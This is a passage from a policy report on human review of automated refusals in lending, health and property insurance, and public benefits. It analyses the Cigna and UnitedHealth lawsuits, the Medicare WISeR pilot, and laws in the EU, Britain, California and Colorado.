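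Both depend on somebody noticing the case. The parents on leave had an adviser who could see that the form did not fit their situation. Customers who apply online have to describe their own finances in fixed boxes, often with no space to add anything else. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave the applicant as the only person handling the data. A bank could add a free-text box and send any application that uses it to an adviser, though advisers would then have to read some long and irrelevant messages.

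### Applicants who never reach a decision

Some people drop out before there is an application to review. Guda and colleagues describe a group of AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for an American consumer credit product. The checks had previously taken a median of two to three days. With the agents, about four in five finished the same day, and the rest went to a person and took up to a week.

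Those figures cover only applicants who passed the lender's two-factor authentication, which required an active mobile number and an active email address. Roughly one in nine applicants had only one of these, typically because they had lost access to an old email account. They could not continue, regardless of their identity documents or credit.

Out of 900 applicants, about 100 never entered the process, 640 got a same-day result and 160 went to a human reviewer. A rule that a person must decide every refusal would not have covered the 100, because the system had not refused them.

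The team considered admitting people with only one channel but dropped the idea, because one channel was not secure enough for a credit product and a separate process for recovering lost accounts would have cost more than the product could support. Guda and colleagues call this a design limitation that no part of their architecture could solve, and say that regulators have not settled what a lender owes these people. They built the single system they describe, and its records are confidential, so the one-in-nine figure may not hold elsewhere. But any lender can count how many applicants leave at each screen. If a tenth of them leave at the same one, the lender could offer a code by post or an identity check at a branch, and treat a customer who can use neither as someone it has refused.

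Human approval also made matters worse for some applicants in this system. The lender's compliance team decided that people above a certain credit score no longer needed an extra identity check. But a person had to approve each new policy before the agents could use it, and until then the agents kept requiring the check. Internal auditors found the mistake, which the system's monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a human reviewer whenever a new policy is waiting for approval.

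### When the score is the decision

European law has had to deal with a split like the one between TOTAL and the lender. In Germany, a credit bureau, usually Schufa, calculates a score that a bank uses to decide on a loan. The bureau can say that it only supplies a number, and the bank can say that its own employee made the decision, so an applicant who objects to an automated refusal might have nobody to complain to.

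The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of that gap in 2023 in a case about Schufa. As Guda and colleagues explain, the court held that producing a credit score can fall under the EU's restrictions on automated decisions if another company "draws strongly" on the score to make or end a contract. The restrictions can therefore apply to a credit bureau even when a bank takes the last step.

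Züger and colleagues read the judgment more broadly, to mean that a decision is still automated when an employee merely accepts the system's recommendation. That reading is sensible, but the case involved one company's score and another company's contract, so applying the ruling to a bank's own traffic lights would extend it.

The court's test also suits TOTAL, although EU law does not govern American mortgages. If a lender's underwriter reads Pruitt's file and could approve it, the Refer has only sent her to a different person. If the lender turns away everyone with a Refer, the scorecard has in effect decided, whatever its output is called. An investigator could distinguish these lenders by following 1,000 referred applicants at each. A lender that underwrites 900 of them and approves 400 is clearly deciding for itself, while one that approves two is probably not. Cases in between are harder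 to judge, because a lender may have good reason to follow an accurate score closely.

### Review on request in the new credit directive

The EU's new consumer credit law, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), avoids much of this argument by giving applicants a right that does not depend on who made the decision. Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. It therefore covers a bank where a human adviser uses a traffic-light rating, even if the adviser thinks hard about every case.

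The consumer can ask the lender for three things:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- a chance to put her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

Article 18(9) is for applicants who do not know they can ask for a human assessment. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her about this right and how to contest the decision.

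Article 18 provides for review on request, whereas HUD's 2003 rule requires review after a Refer, before the loan can be refused. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review, though a delay matters less for a sofa bought on credit than for a house that another buyer wants. It also doesn't say how independent the reviewer has to be. A bank might comply by having the same adviser look again at the same automated result, but it would then struggle to explain how the customer's point of view had affected the review.

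The rest of Article 18 limits what a reviewer can do for the applicant. The lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to meet her obligations. Once the lender has signed the agreement, it cannot cancel it or worsen its terms because the assessment was faulty, unless she knowingly hid or falsified information. This protects borrowers from losing a loan through the lender's mistake, but it also makes a wrong approval harder to undo, which may make reviewers more cautious about reversing a refusal. The man with the severance pay should still have a good chance on review, because the article requires lenders to consider income and other financial circumstances and forbids them to rely only on credit history.

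The new rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026, but a directive applies to consumers through national law, and governments have moved at different speeds. In May 2026, A&L Goodbody's *Consumer Credit Directive 2 (CCD2)* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published its legislation, although the deadline had passed the previous November. The law firm expected the Irish text to follow the directive closely. A rejected applicant therefore has to check whether her country's law is in force before she relies on Article 18(8). Even where it is, the right would be of little use to the applicants who lacked a second contact channel, because no lender had assessed their creditworthiness.

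## Insurance: laws that require a person to make the denial

In many American states, a health insurer may not reject a claim on medical grounds until one of its doctors has reviewed it. These laws already require the kind of human decision that supporters of built-in review want for benefits and credit. Disputes over Cigna, UnitedHealth and a new Medicare pilot concern whether the doctor makes that decision in practice.

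### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that showed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his company's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors had signed the denial letter. According to ProPublica, she denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

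Cigna calls the process PxDx, for procedure-to-diagnosis. A bill carries one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's condition, and Cigna keeps a list of which conditions justify which procedures. The software can approve a claim if the codes match, and otherwise sends it to a medical director to sign. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

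Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. At 12 minutes a case, the same denials would have taken 60,000 hours, the full-time work of about 175 doctors over those two months.

A doctor may need only seconds to review a claim if the codes are enough to decide it. In van Terheyden's case they were not, because his doctor had ordered the test to find out whether he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

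The system also changed which claims were worth denying. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, said insurers used to pay many small bills because reviewing them cost more than paying them. A denial reviewed by a nurse and a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test it had been paying for without review. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which would not have covered a review costing a few hundred dollars.

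So the old review protected patients with small claims even if the reviewers never caught a mistake, because it made small denials unprofitable. It also led Cigna to pay for some tests that patients didn't need. Muney argues that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, and that manual review of every denial would add administrative costs to medicine.

Appeals do little to check denials because few people file them. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even that is well above the rate in federal data for 2021, cited by PBS, which show that customers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials.

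### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It says PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also points out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care, although the patient may be left with the bill.

The *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) sets out both sides' positions in a proposed class action in California. The plaintiffs allege that doctors rubber-stamped an algorithm's denials. Cigna replies that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It also points to a sentence in ProPublica's article that describes PxDx as a cheap way to find claims Cigna was entitled to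 refuse, though that sentence comes in the middle of Muney's account.

In both accounts, software picks out the claims and a doctor signs the denials. They differ on how long the doctor spent and on whether checking codes against a policy is a medical review. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That could matter under newer laws, because a statute that restricts AI or algorithms may not cover a simple list of matching codes unless it defines those words broadly.

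In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for benefits and removed several plaintiffs from the case. He let others proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. He made no finding about how the doctors worked.

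The case is moving slowly. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask at the end of October 2026 for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The schedule at the time set the trial for November 2027, more than five years after van Terheyden's denial.

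### nH Predict and the timing of reviews

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide many older Americans with their Medicare benefits. Suppose Joan Pruitt's mother breaks a hip and moves from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Her plan pays only while she needs that level of care, so someone has to keep deciding whether she still does.

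The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to end patients' coverage. They put the program's error rate at 90%, based on how often patients who challenged a denial won.

UnitedHealth Group gives its defence in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much therapy she will need, how far she will recover, where she will go next and how likely she is to return to hospital. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed staff) may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The company says that only these doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient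 and do not rely on nH Predict.

If that is accurate, UnitedHealth uses the same approve-or-refer structure as the FHA's mortgage scorecard, with an extra layer of staff. The filing doesn't include the number of cases the doctors handle. If each coordinator referred two cases a day, each doctor would get about 33 and have nearly 15 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If each coordinator referred ten, the doctor would have about three minutes per case.

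The program could also affect denials without any doctor seeing its output. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review a patient's stay, although they set the schedule themselves. If each review carries a 5% risk of wrongly ending coverage, a patient reviewed four times faces a risk of about 19%, even if every review is equally careful. An early review date may also help, since it gives the family time to arrange care at home.

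The insurer could test for this influence by hiding the predictions from coordinators for a random half of patients, then comparing how often and how early coverage ended in each group. If the program only helps with planning, as the company maintains, the denial rates should be about the same.

### What the UnitedHealth rulings have decided

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. So far, this written promise has been easier to enforce than the laws the plaintiffs also relied on.

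*Order* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care, what savings it expected, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the program. It does not have to disclose the source code. This division is sensible because staff incentives are probably better evidence of whether the doctors were free to disagree than the code would be.

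The order did not resolve whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It cited a 2024 U.S. Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth started using naviHealth, its staff and its software at the same time, so the increase cannot show which of them caused it.

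In May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for class certification. By August the parties were arguing over a defence that, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth had tried to add more than a year after the deadline.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

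The 90% figure in the UnitedHealth complaint covers only people who challenged a denial, and they may differ from those who did not. National figures have the same limitation. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval before treatment, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

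At these rates, every 1,000 denials led to 115 appeals and about 93 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 885. If 5% of those were wrong, about 14% of all denials should have been reversed, and if half were wrong, about 54% should have been. The appeal figures are consistent with any share from 9% to 98%.

A reversal may not mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case, the reviewer decided correctly based on the file, but the patient still had to wait for care she was entitled to. To reduce these cases, an insurer would do better to have someone call the doctor's office for the missing documents before denying the request.

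Denial rates can also mislead in comparisons between insurers. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers, and Elevance denied 4.2%, the lowest. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one, so both issued about 13 denials for every 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services will approve most of those requests, which lowers its denial rate without making its members any better off.

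Overturn rates varied too, from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. A high rate could result from careless denials, lenient appeal decisions or incomplete initial requests. To find the error rate, an insurer or regulator would have to take a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed, and have independent doctors decide each case again. Nobody can yet tell from the federal data even which services insurers deny most often, though Medicare's administrators began a pilot this year to collect that detail.

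### Four things a law can ask for

Recent state laws on AI in health insurance are all meant to keep a person in the decision, but they differ in whether they require a signature, a qualification, independent judgment or proof.

| Requirement | Laws | How an insurer might comply with little real review |
|---|---|---|
| A signature: AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Iowa's HF 2635; Nebraska's 2025 law | A doctor signs a batch, or the insurer names its coverage policy as a second basis |
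| A qualification: a clinical peer must take part before an AI denial | Georgia's SB 444 | A doctor from the right field signs the batch |
| Independent medical judgment | Utah's SB 319; Arizona's 2025 law | The doctor certifies that she used her own judgment, and nobody checks |
| Proof: the insurer must open its use of the software to inspection | Maryland's and Texas's 2025 laws | The records show who signed but not what that person read |

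A ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a denial stops the simplest kind of automatic denial, in which no person is involved. It would probably have stopped little at Cigna, where a doctor signed every PxDx denial. The word "sole" creates the same problem here as "solely" did in HUD's later descriptions of its mortgage rule.

Georgia's requirement is stronger because a clinical peer, usually someone in the same or a similar field as the treating doctor, is more likely to notice when a rule does not suit a patient. A bone specialist might have seen at once why van Terheyden needed his test, but she would have to look at his file. Georgia requires the peer only to take part in the decision, not to make it, so an insurer might argue that a specialist who approved the list of codes had taken part in every denial that followed from it.

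Independent judgment comes closest to what patients presumably expect. Arizona's law requires the medical director to review each denial individually and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Spending 1.2 seconds on a case would be strong evidence that a reviewer had not met such a requirement. But independent judgment is hard to verify, because it happens in the reviewer's head and the signature looks the same whether or not the doctor read the file.

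Older laws already had some of these requirements. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on a California statute that they read as reserving decisions on medical necessity for licensed doctors. Maryland requires doctors who review claims for certain employers' plans to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who only rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply. By then, Cigna had used its system for more than a decade while many states required a doctor's review. Those states mostly lacked a routine way to find out how long the review took.

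Maryland requires insurers to check the performance of their tools at least quarterly, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a company's use of automated systems at any time. Texas also goes further than the sole-basis laws by barring automated systems from making an adverse decision, even partly, though it permits software for administrative support. The law's effect will depend largely on whether a coverage recommendation counts as administrative support. If software sorts claims into "approve" and "needs a doctor", an insurer can call this administration, but a patient could reply that the doctor already knows the software did not recommend approval.

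To inspect these reviews effectively, a regulator would need records showing which documents the doctor opened and for how long, how often each doctor disagreed with the software, what share of planted errors each one caught, and how many unappealed denials an outside doctor would reverse. Those records would let a regulator enforce even Iowa's weaker wording quite strictly. Doctors may do little more than sign the denials if the regulator lacks this information, even under the best wording in the table.

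Indiana's law concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service than the one billed. If a doctor bills $220 for a long consultation and the insurer pays $130 for a short one, the insurer hasn't denied the claim, but the doctor has lost $90 and may try to collect it from the patient. This report's definition of an adverse decision therefore includes downcoding. A law that covers only outright denials gives insurers a reason to downcode claims instead of denying them.

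None of these laws requires insurers to build the restriction into their software. An insurer can keep software that is capable of denying claims, as long as the insurer does not use it to do so. Removing that capability would make compliance easier to prove.

### Home and motor claims

A law can put licensed doctors in charge of health insurance denials. Home and motor insurance has claims adjusters, who inspect damage and estimate repair costs, and in many claims the dispute is over how much to pay.

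A Florida bill would have required a qualified person to make any decision to deny all or part of a claim, including for these kinds of insurance. It passed the state House but failed in the Senate. A5494 has raised the same dispute in New Jersey's legislature.

Insurers' main argument against such bills is that existing law already forbids them to deny valid claims. A company that wrongly refuses to pay for a roof repair is liable whether an adjuster or a program made the mistake. Insurers say a special rule for software would therefore add paperwork without giving the homeowner any new right to payment. This argument is sound for people who sue or complain, but existing law does little for those who accept a denial letter, and prior review is meant to help them.

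Insurers can also object that review would slow down claims after a disaster, when adjusters are scarce. The delay depends on how thorough the review is. Suppose a hurricane brings 50,000 claims, and the software marks 10,000 of them for denial because the damage costs less than the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Reviewing each of these for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 adjusters for a week. That is a real burden in a bad month, but not an impossible one. Visiting every house would take much longer and might not be feasible.

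They have a better case when a denial is based on a plain fact, such as a policy that lapsed before the storm. A bill could exempt denials made on a short list of grounds that the insurer can prove from its own records, and require a person to make any denial that depends on the cause or cost of the damage.

Partial denials are harder to define. Suppose a storm damages Pruitt's roof. Her builder quotes $18,000, and the insurer's software estimates $7,000 from photographs. After a $5,000 deductible, she receives $2,000. The insurer can say that it paid the claim in full at the correct price, while Pruitt sees a denial of $11,000. A rule that covers partial denials but not low estimates would leave out many of the disagreements homeowners care about. A legislature could require human review whenever the software's figure is, for example, more than 20% below the customer's documented quote,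 though some builders would then inflate their quotes.

### WISeR: a human decision by a contractor paid for denials

Traditional Medicare, the government's insurance for older people, has rarely made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot applies to treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Six technology companies use AI to help assess the requests.

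The pilot requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review any request before the company denies it, according to *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. If a doctor treats the patient without submitting a request first, a clinician reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

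However, the clinicians work for the contractors, who earn money from denials. CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending that each valid denial avoids. It pays nothing for a denial that a doctor later gets reversed, and it pays only once per patient for each service, however many times the request is resubmitted. CMS says this rewards getting the decision right the first time, because the contractor bears the cost of every repeat review.

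An invented example shows where the incentive remains. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 and the contractor's share is 20%, so a denial earns $200 and an approval earns nothing. If doctors get half of all wrong denials reversed, a wrong denial still earns $100 on average, less the cost of the extra reviews. Let q be the share of wrong denials that end in reversal and P a penalty for each reversal. Ignoring review costs, wrong denials stop paying only when

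P > 200 × (1 − q) / q.

With half of them reversed, the penalty would have to exceed $200. If only a tenth were reversed, it would have to exceed $1,800.

CMS also audits the companies and cuts their pay for inaccurate or late decisions. EFF, a digital rights group that sued the agency for records of the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. In the example, that would take at most $20 off the $200. The agency can also withhold payment or remove a contractor, which would be a much stronger deterrent if it were likely.

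HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* that, according to the records, contractors could keep up to 25% of the savings and CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS could remove most of that incentive by paying a flat fee for each decision and deducting money for any wrongful approvals or denials its audits find.

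### The pilot's first results

Two contractors turned down more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records EFF obtained. One of them, Virtix, which handles Washington, denied more requests than it approved. Those totals do not show how many denials were wrong, and some of the treatments may well have deserved closer scrutiny.

The best-known figures come from Texas. Healthcare Dive reports that EFF's lawsuit cited a newspaper investigation in which the share of requests approved rose from 62% at first to 84% after human review. If human review caused the whole increase, it led to the approval of 58% of the requests not approved at first, which would make it very valuable. But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62% as requests approved on the doctor's first try, so some of the later approvals may have come because the doctor's office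 resubmitted the request with better documents.

Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it never uses its technology to deny care, only to automate approvals. This claim is consistent with both readings of the 62%, because software that can only approve requests still determines which patients have to wait. The final approval rate of 84% is lower than the 92% of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers approve in full, but higher than the 77% approved in traditional Medicare's older prior authorization schemes in 2024. The treatments differ, so neither comparison shows whether the Texas reviewers are strict.

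Much of the reported harm came from delay. The contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but they missed that limit on a significant number of requests, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. The rule on human review did not help patients whose requests were delayed, because nobody had denied those requests. One Ohio practice wrote that patients were calling in tears because their procedures were on hold.

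Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. CMS kept to the date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was the right default for a system that could not yet decide properly, though it cost Medicare some money. But by March, doctors were complaining about slow answers and poor communication.

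The pilot also affects people whose doctors never submit a request. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the level before the pilot, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services outside the pilot, so the approval requirement probably caused the fall.

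Neprash said the key question was whether the missing care had been wasteful or necessary, which the data could not show. Some patients will have received a denial, some will still have been waiting, and others will have had doctors who decided that the treatment was not worth the paperwork. Only a denial carries a clinician's signature. A slow study could settle the matter by following a sample of patients who would previously have had an injection and asking independent doctors which of them needed one.

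Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six contractors for explanations or corrective plans, so it was exercising some oversight. Public information about that oversight is still limited. CMS records list Virtix among the companies told to submit a corrective plan, but Virtix says it never received one, according to Healthcare Dive. Members of Congress have asked CMS when it will release its audits, how long doctors wait to discuss a denial with another clinician, and how many decisions those discussions overturn. GAO has concluded that the notice announcing the pilot is a rule that CMS must submit to Congress for review. A 2025 planning document lists services that CMS might add in later years, including cancer treatment and air ambulances, for which even a 72-hour wait could be too long.

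## Who decides: suppliers, deployers and legislators

American state laws on health insurance denials bind the insurer, which is the deployer, and do not regulate how suppliers build the software. A legislature could instead forbid suppliers to sell a system that can refuse people by itself. A European Union law leaves room for both approaches, while newer laws in Britain, California and Colorado leave much of the choice to deployers.

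### Both designs in one article

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires suppliers, which the Act calls providers, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(3), the supplier can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible", or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

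The supplier of Joan Pruitt's claims system could therefore deliver software with no route from "scored" to "refused", or deliver the version with a flag and tell the agency in the manual to keep the flag on. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator might object to relying on a manual when a review gate takes a few lines of code. But the article does not say that a supplier must build oversight in whenever possible rather than leave it to the deployer.

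The manual would still have legal force because Article 26 requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions. It also requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even though the software would permit it, an agency that turned the flag off against the instructions would break the law.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They could reverse a refusal after the letter has gone out, so the Article does not require a person to decide every refusal. The Act comes closest to mandatory review in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The legislators did not extend that rule to benefits, credit or insurance. *Mandatory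 Review Workflow*, the compliance guide that allows no flag or administrator override, therefore sets a stricter standard than the Act.

### What the AI Act covers, and when it starts

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. For benefits, it covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. For credit, it covers systems that assess creditworthiness or produce a credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. For insurance, it covers only systems used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

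Pruitt's unemployment claim and mortgage application would be covered, but her claim for storm damage to her roof would not. The insurance entry concerns who gets a policy and at what price, so it also appears not to cover software that refuses claims on an existing health policy.

The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Michigan's logic trees and Robodebt's income averaging would probably not have counted as AI.

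The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as these. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the main reason was that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

For some applicants, the delay may last beyond the new date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that systems already on the market by then have to comply only if they are substantially modified later. Cooley adds that this exemption applies by type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards. A supplier could launch a claims system in November 2027 and avoid redesigning it for years. It might also hesitate to add a review gate, in case the change counted as substantial and brought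 the whole system under the Act.

Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Cooley describes it as an extension for systems intended for their use. Orrick mentions it in a note to the rule on older systems. Orrick's reading is closer to the original Act, which gave existing public-sector systems until 2030 to comply. On either reading, an agency like Pruitt's could use a non-compliant old system for two years and eight months after private lenders' new systems have to comply.

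### Prior review, or a right to ask

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, regulates the decision, not the product used to make it. Article 22 applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including refusals of benefits and loans. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, an organisation may leave such a decision to software only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent.

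Article 22 requires a person in the decision by default but lets the deployer remove that person on certain grounds. If the ground is a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. If the ground is a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. This last ground matters most for benefits, because a government can pass a law that authorises its own agencies to refuse people automatically.

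Britain reversed its default rule on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) explains that organisations may now rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for processing personal data when they automate a significant decision. The British regulator, the ICO, calls this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026). Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so automatically refusing a disability benefit is harder than automatically refusing a credit card.

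Using the right to challenge a refusal can take months. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives organisations up to a month to act on a request for human intervention, and two more months if the request is complex. Pruitt's appeal took eight weeks, so a deployer that took the full three months would leave her without money for longer than the agency did.

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025 and gave businesses until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision. A consumer can then opt out, which would involve a person in the decision from the start. But a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets the consumer appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. The business therefore chooses whether to offer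 the opt-out or the appeal, and most businesses will presumably prefer the appeal because few people file one.

California's rules cover lending but not insurance or government benefits, and the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial privacy rules.

### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" review

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers lending, insurance and public benefits, and its definition of an adverse outcome is unusually broad. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it includes denials, terminations and material reductions. It also includes terms materially worse than similar people get, if those terms are likely to limit access to the service. A deployer must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially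 reasonable".

Pruitt could use the right of correction to have her missing wages added, but not to change her score of 0.81, because the law does not require deployers to correct predictions or scores. The correction would help her only if the agency recalculated the score from the corrected wages.

Whether review is commercially reasonable will depend partly on how many people request it. Suppose an agency issues 2,000 automatic refusals a day and 1% of the applicants ask for review, which is roughly the appeal rate in American health insurance. At 12 minutes each, the 20 reviews take four hours, and the agency would struggle to call that unreasonable. If a faulty rule suddenly refuses 20,000 people and a quarter of them ask for review, the agency needs 1,000 hours. A deployer therefore has the strongest argument against reviewing refusals when its software has gone badly wrong. The attorney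 general could address this by treating a surge in requests as a reason to suspend automatic refusals.

The exceptions may matter more than that phrase. Davis Wright Tremaine report that the law excludes certain uses in fraud prevention, largely exempts health care organisations covered by federal privacy law, and generally treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms. Pruitt's score is the chance that her claim is false, so an agency might argue that it was preventing fraud when it refused her.

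The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may come later. *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (Moore & Van Allen, 2026) reported on November 27 that the state had adopted detailed rules, which still needed a formal opinion and publication before becoming final. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has challenged the law in federal court. It has 28 days after the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* (Grande, 2026) reports that technology companies and banks have also objected to the rules and the short time allowed for compliance.

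| Law | Starting date | When a person has to be involved | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Before the decision, unless a contract, a law or consent permits automation | Governments can authorise their own automation |
| Britain's reform | 5 February 2026 | After the decision, on request | The answer can take one to three months |
| California's rules | January 1, 2027 | Before the decision if the consumer opts out, or on appeal | The business can offer only the appeal |
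| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold | After the decision, on request | Review only where "commercially reasonable" |
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | Someone must be able to override the system | Unmodified older systems are exempt |

None of these laws requires a person to decide every refusal beforehand. SNAP's staffing rules and some state insurance laws come closer, but each covers only one field.

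Legislators can also change the rules. In 2026, Britain relaxed its limits on automation, the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the law would have required deployers to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of their systems every year. A human review step built into software that an agency had already bought would have stayed in place through all these changes until someone paid to remove it.

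### When a person's involvement counts

Under the GDPR and the British and Californian rules, a deployer can avoid many duties by showing that a person was genuinely involved in the decision. Regulators therefore need a way to tell genuine review from nominal review.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria for human review. The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system, and consider the relevant data. All five criteria apply to every decision, and the review must happen before the organisation applies the result. Designing the system does not count as review, and neither do spot checks, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

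This guidance is still a draft. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported in August that the ICO planned to publish the final version that summer. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but the code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

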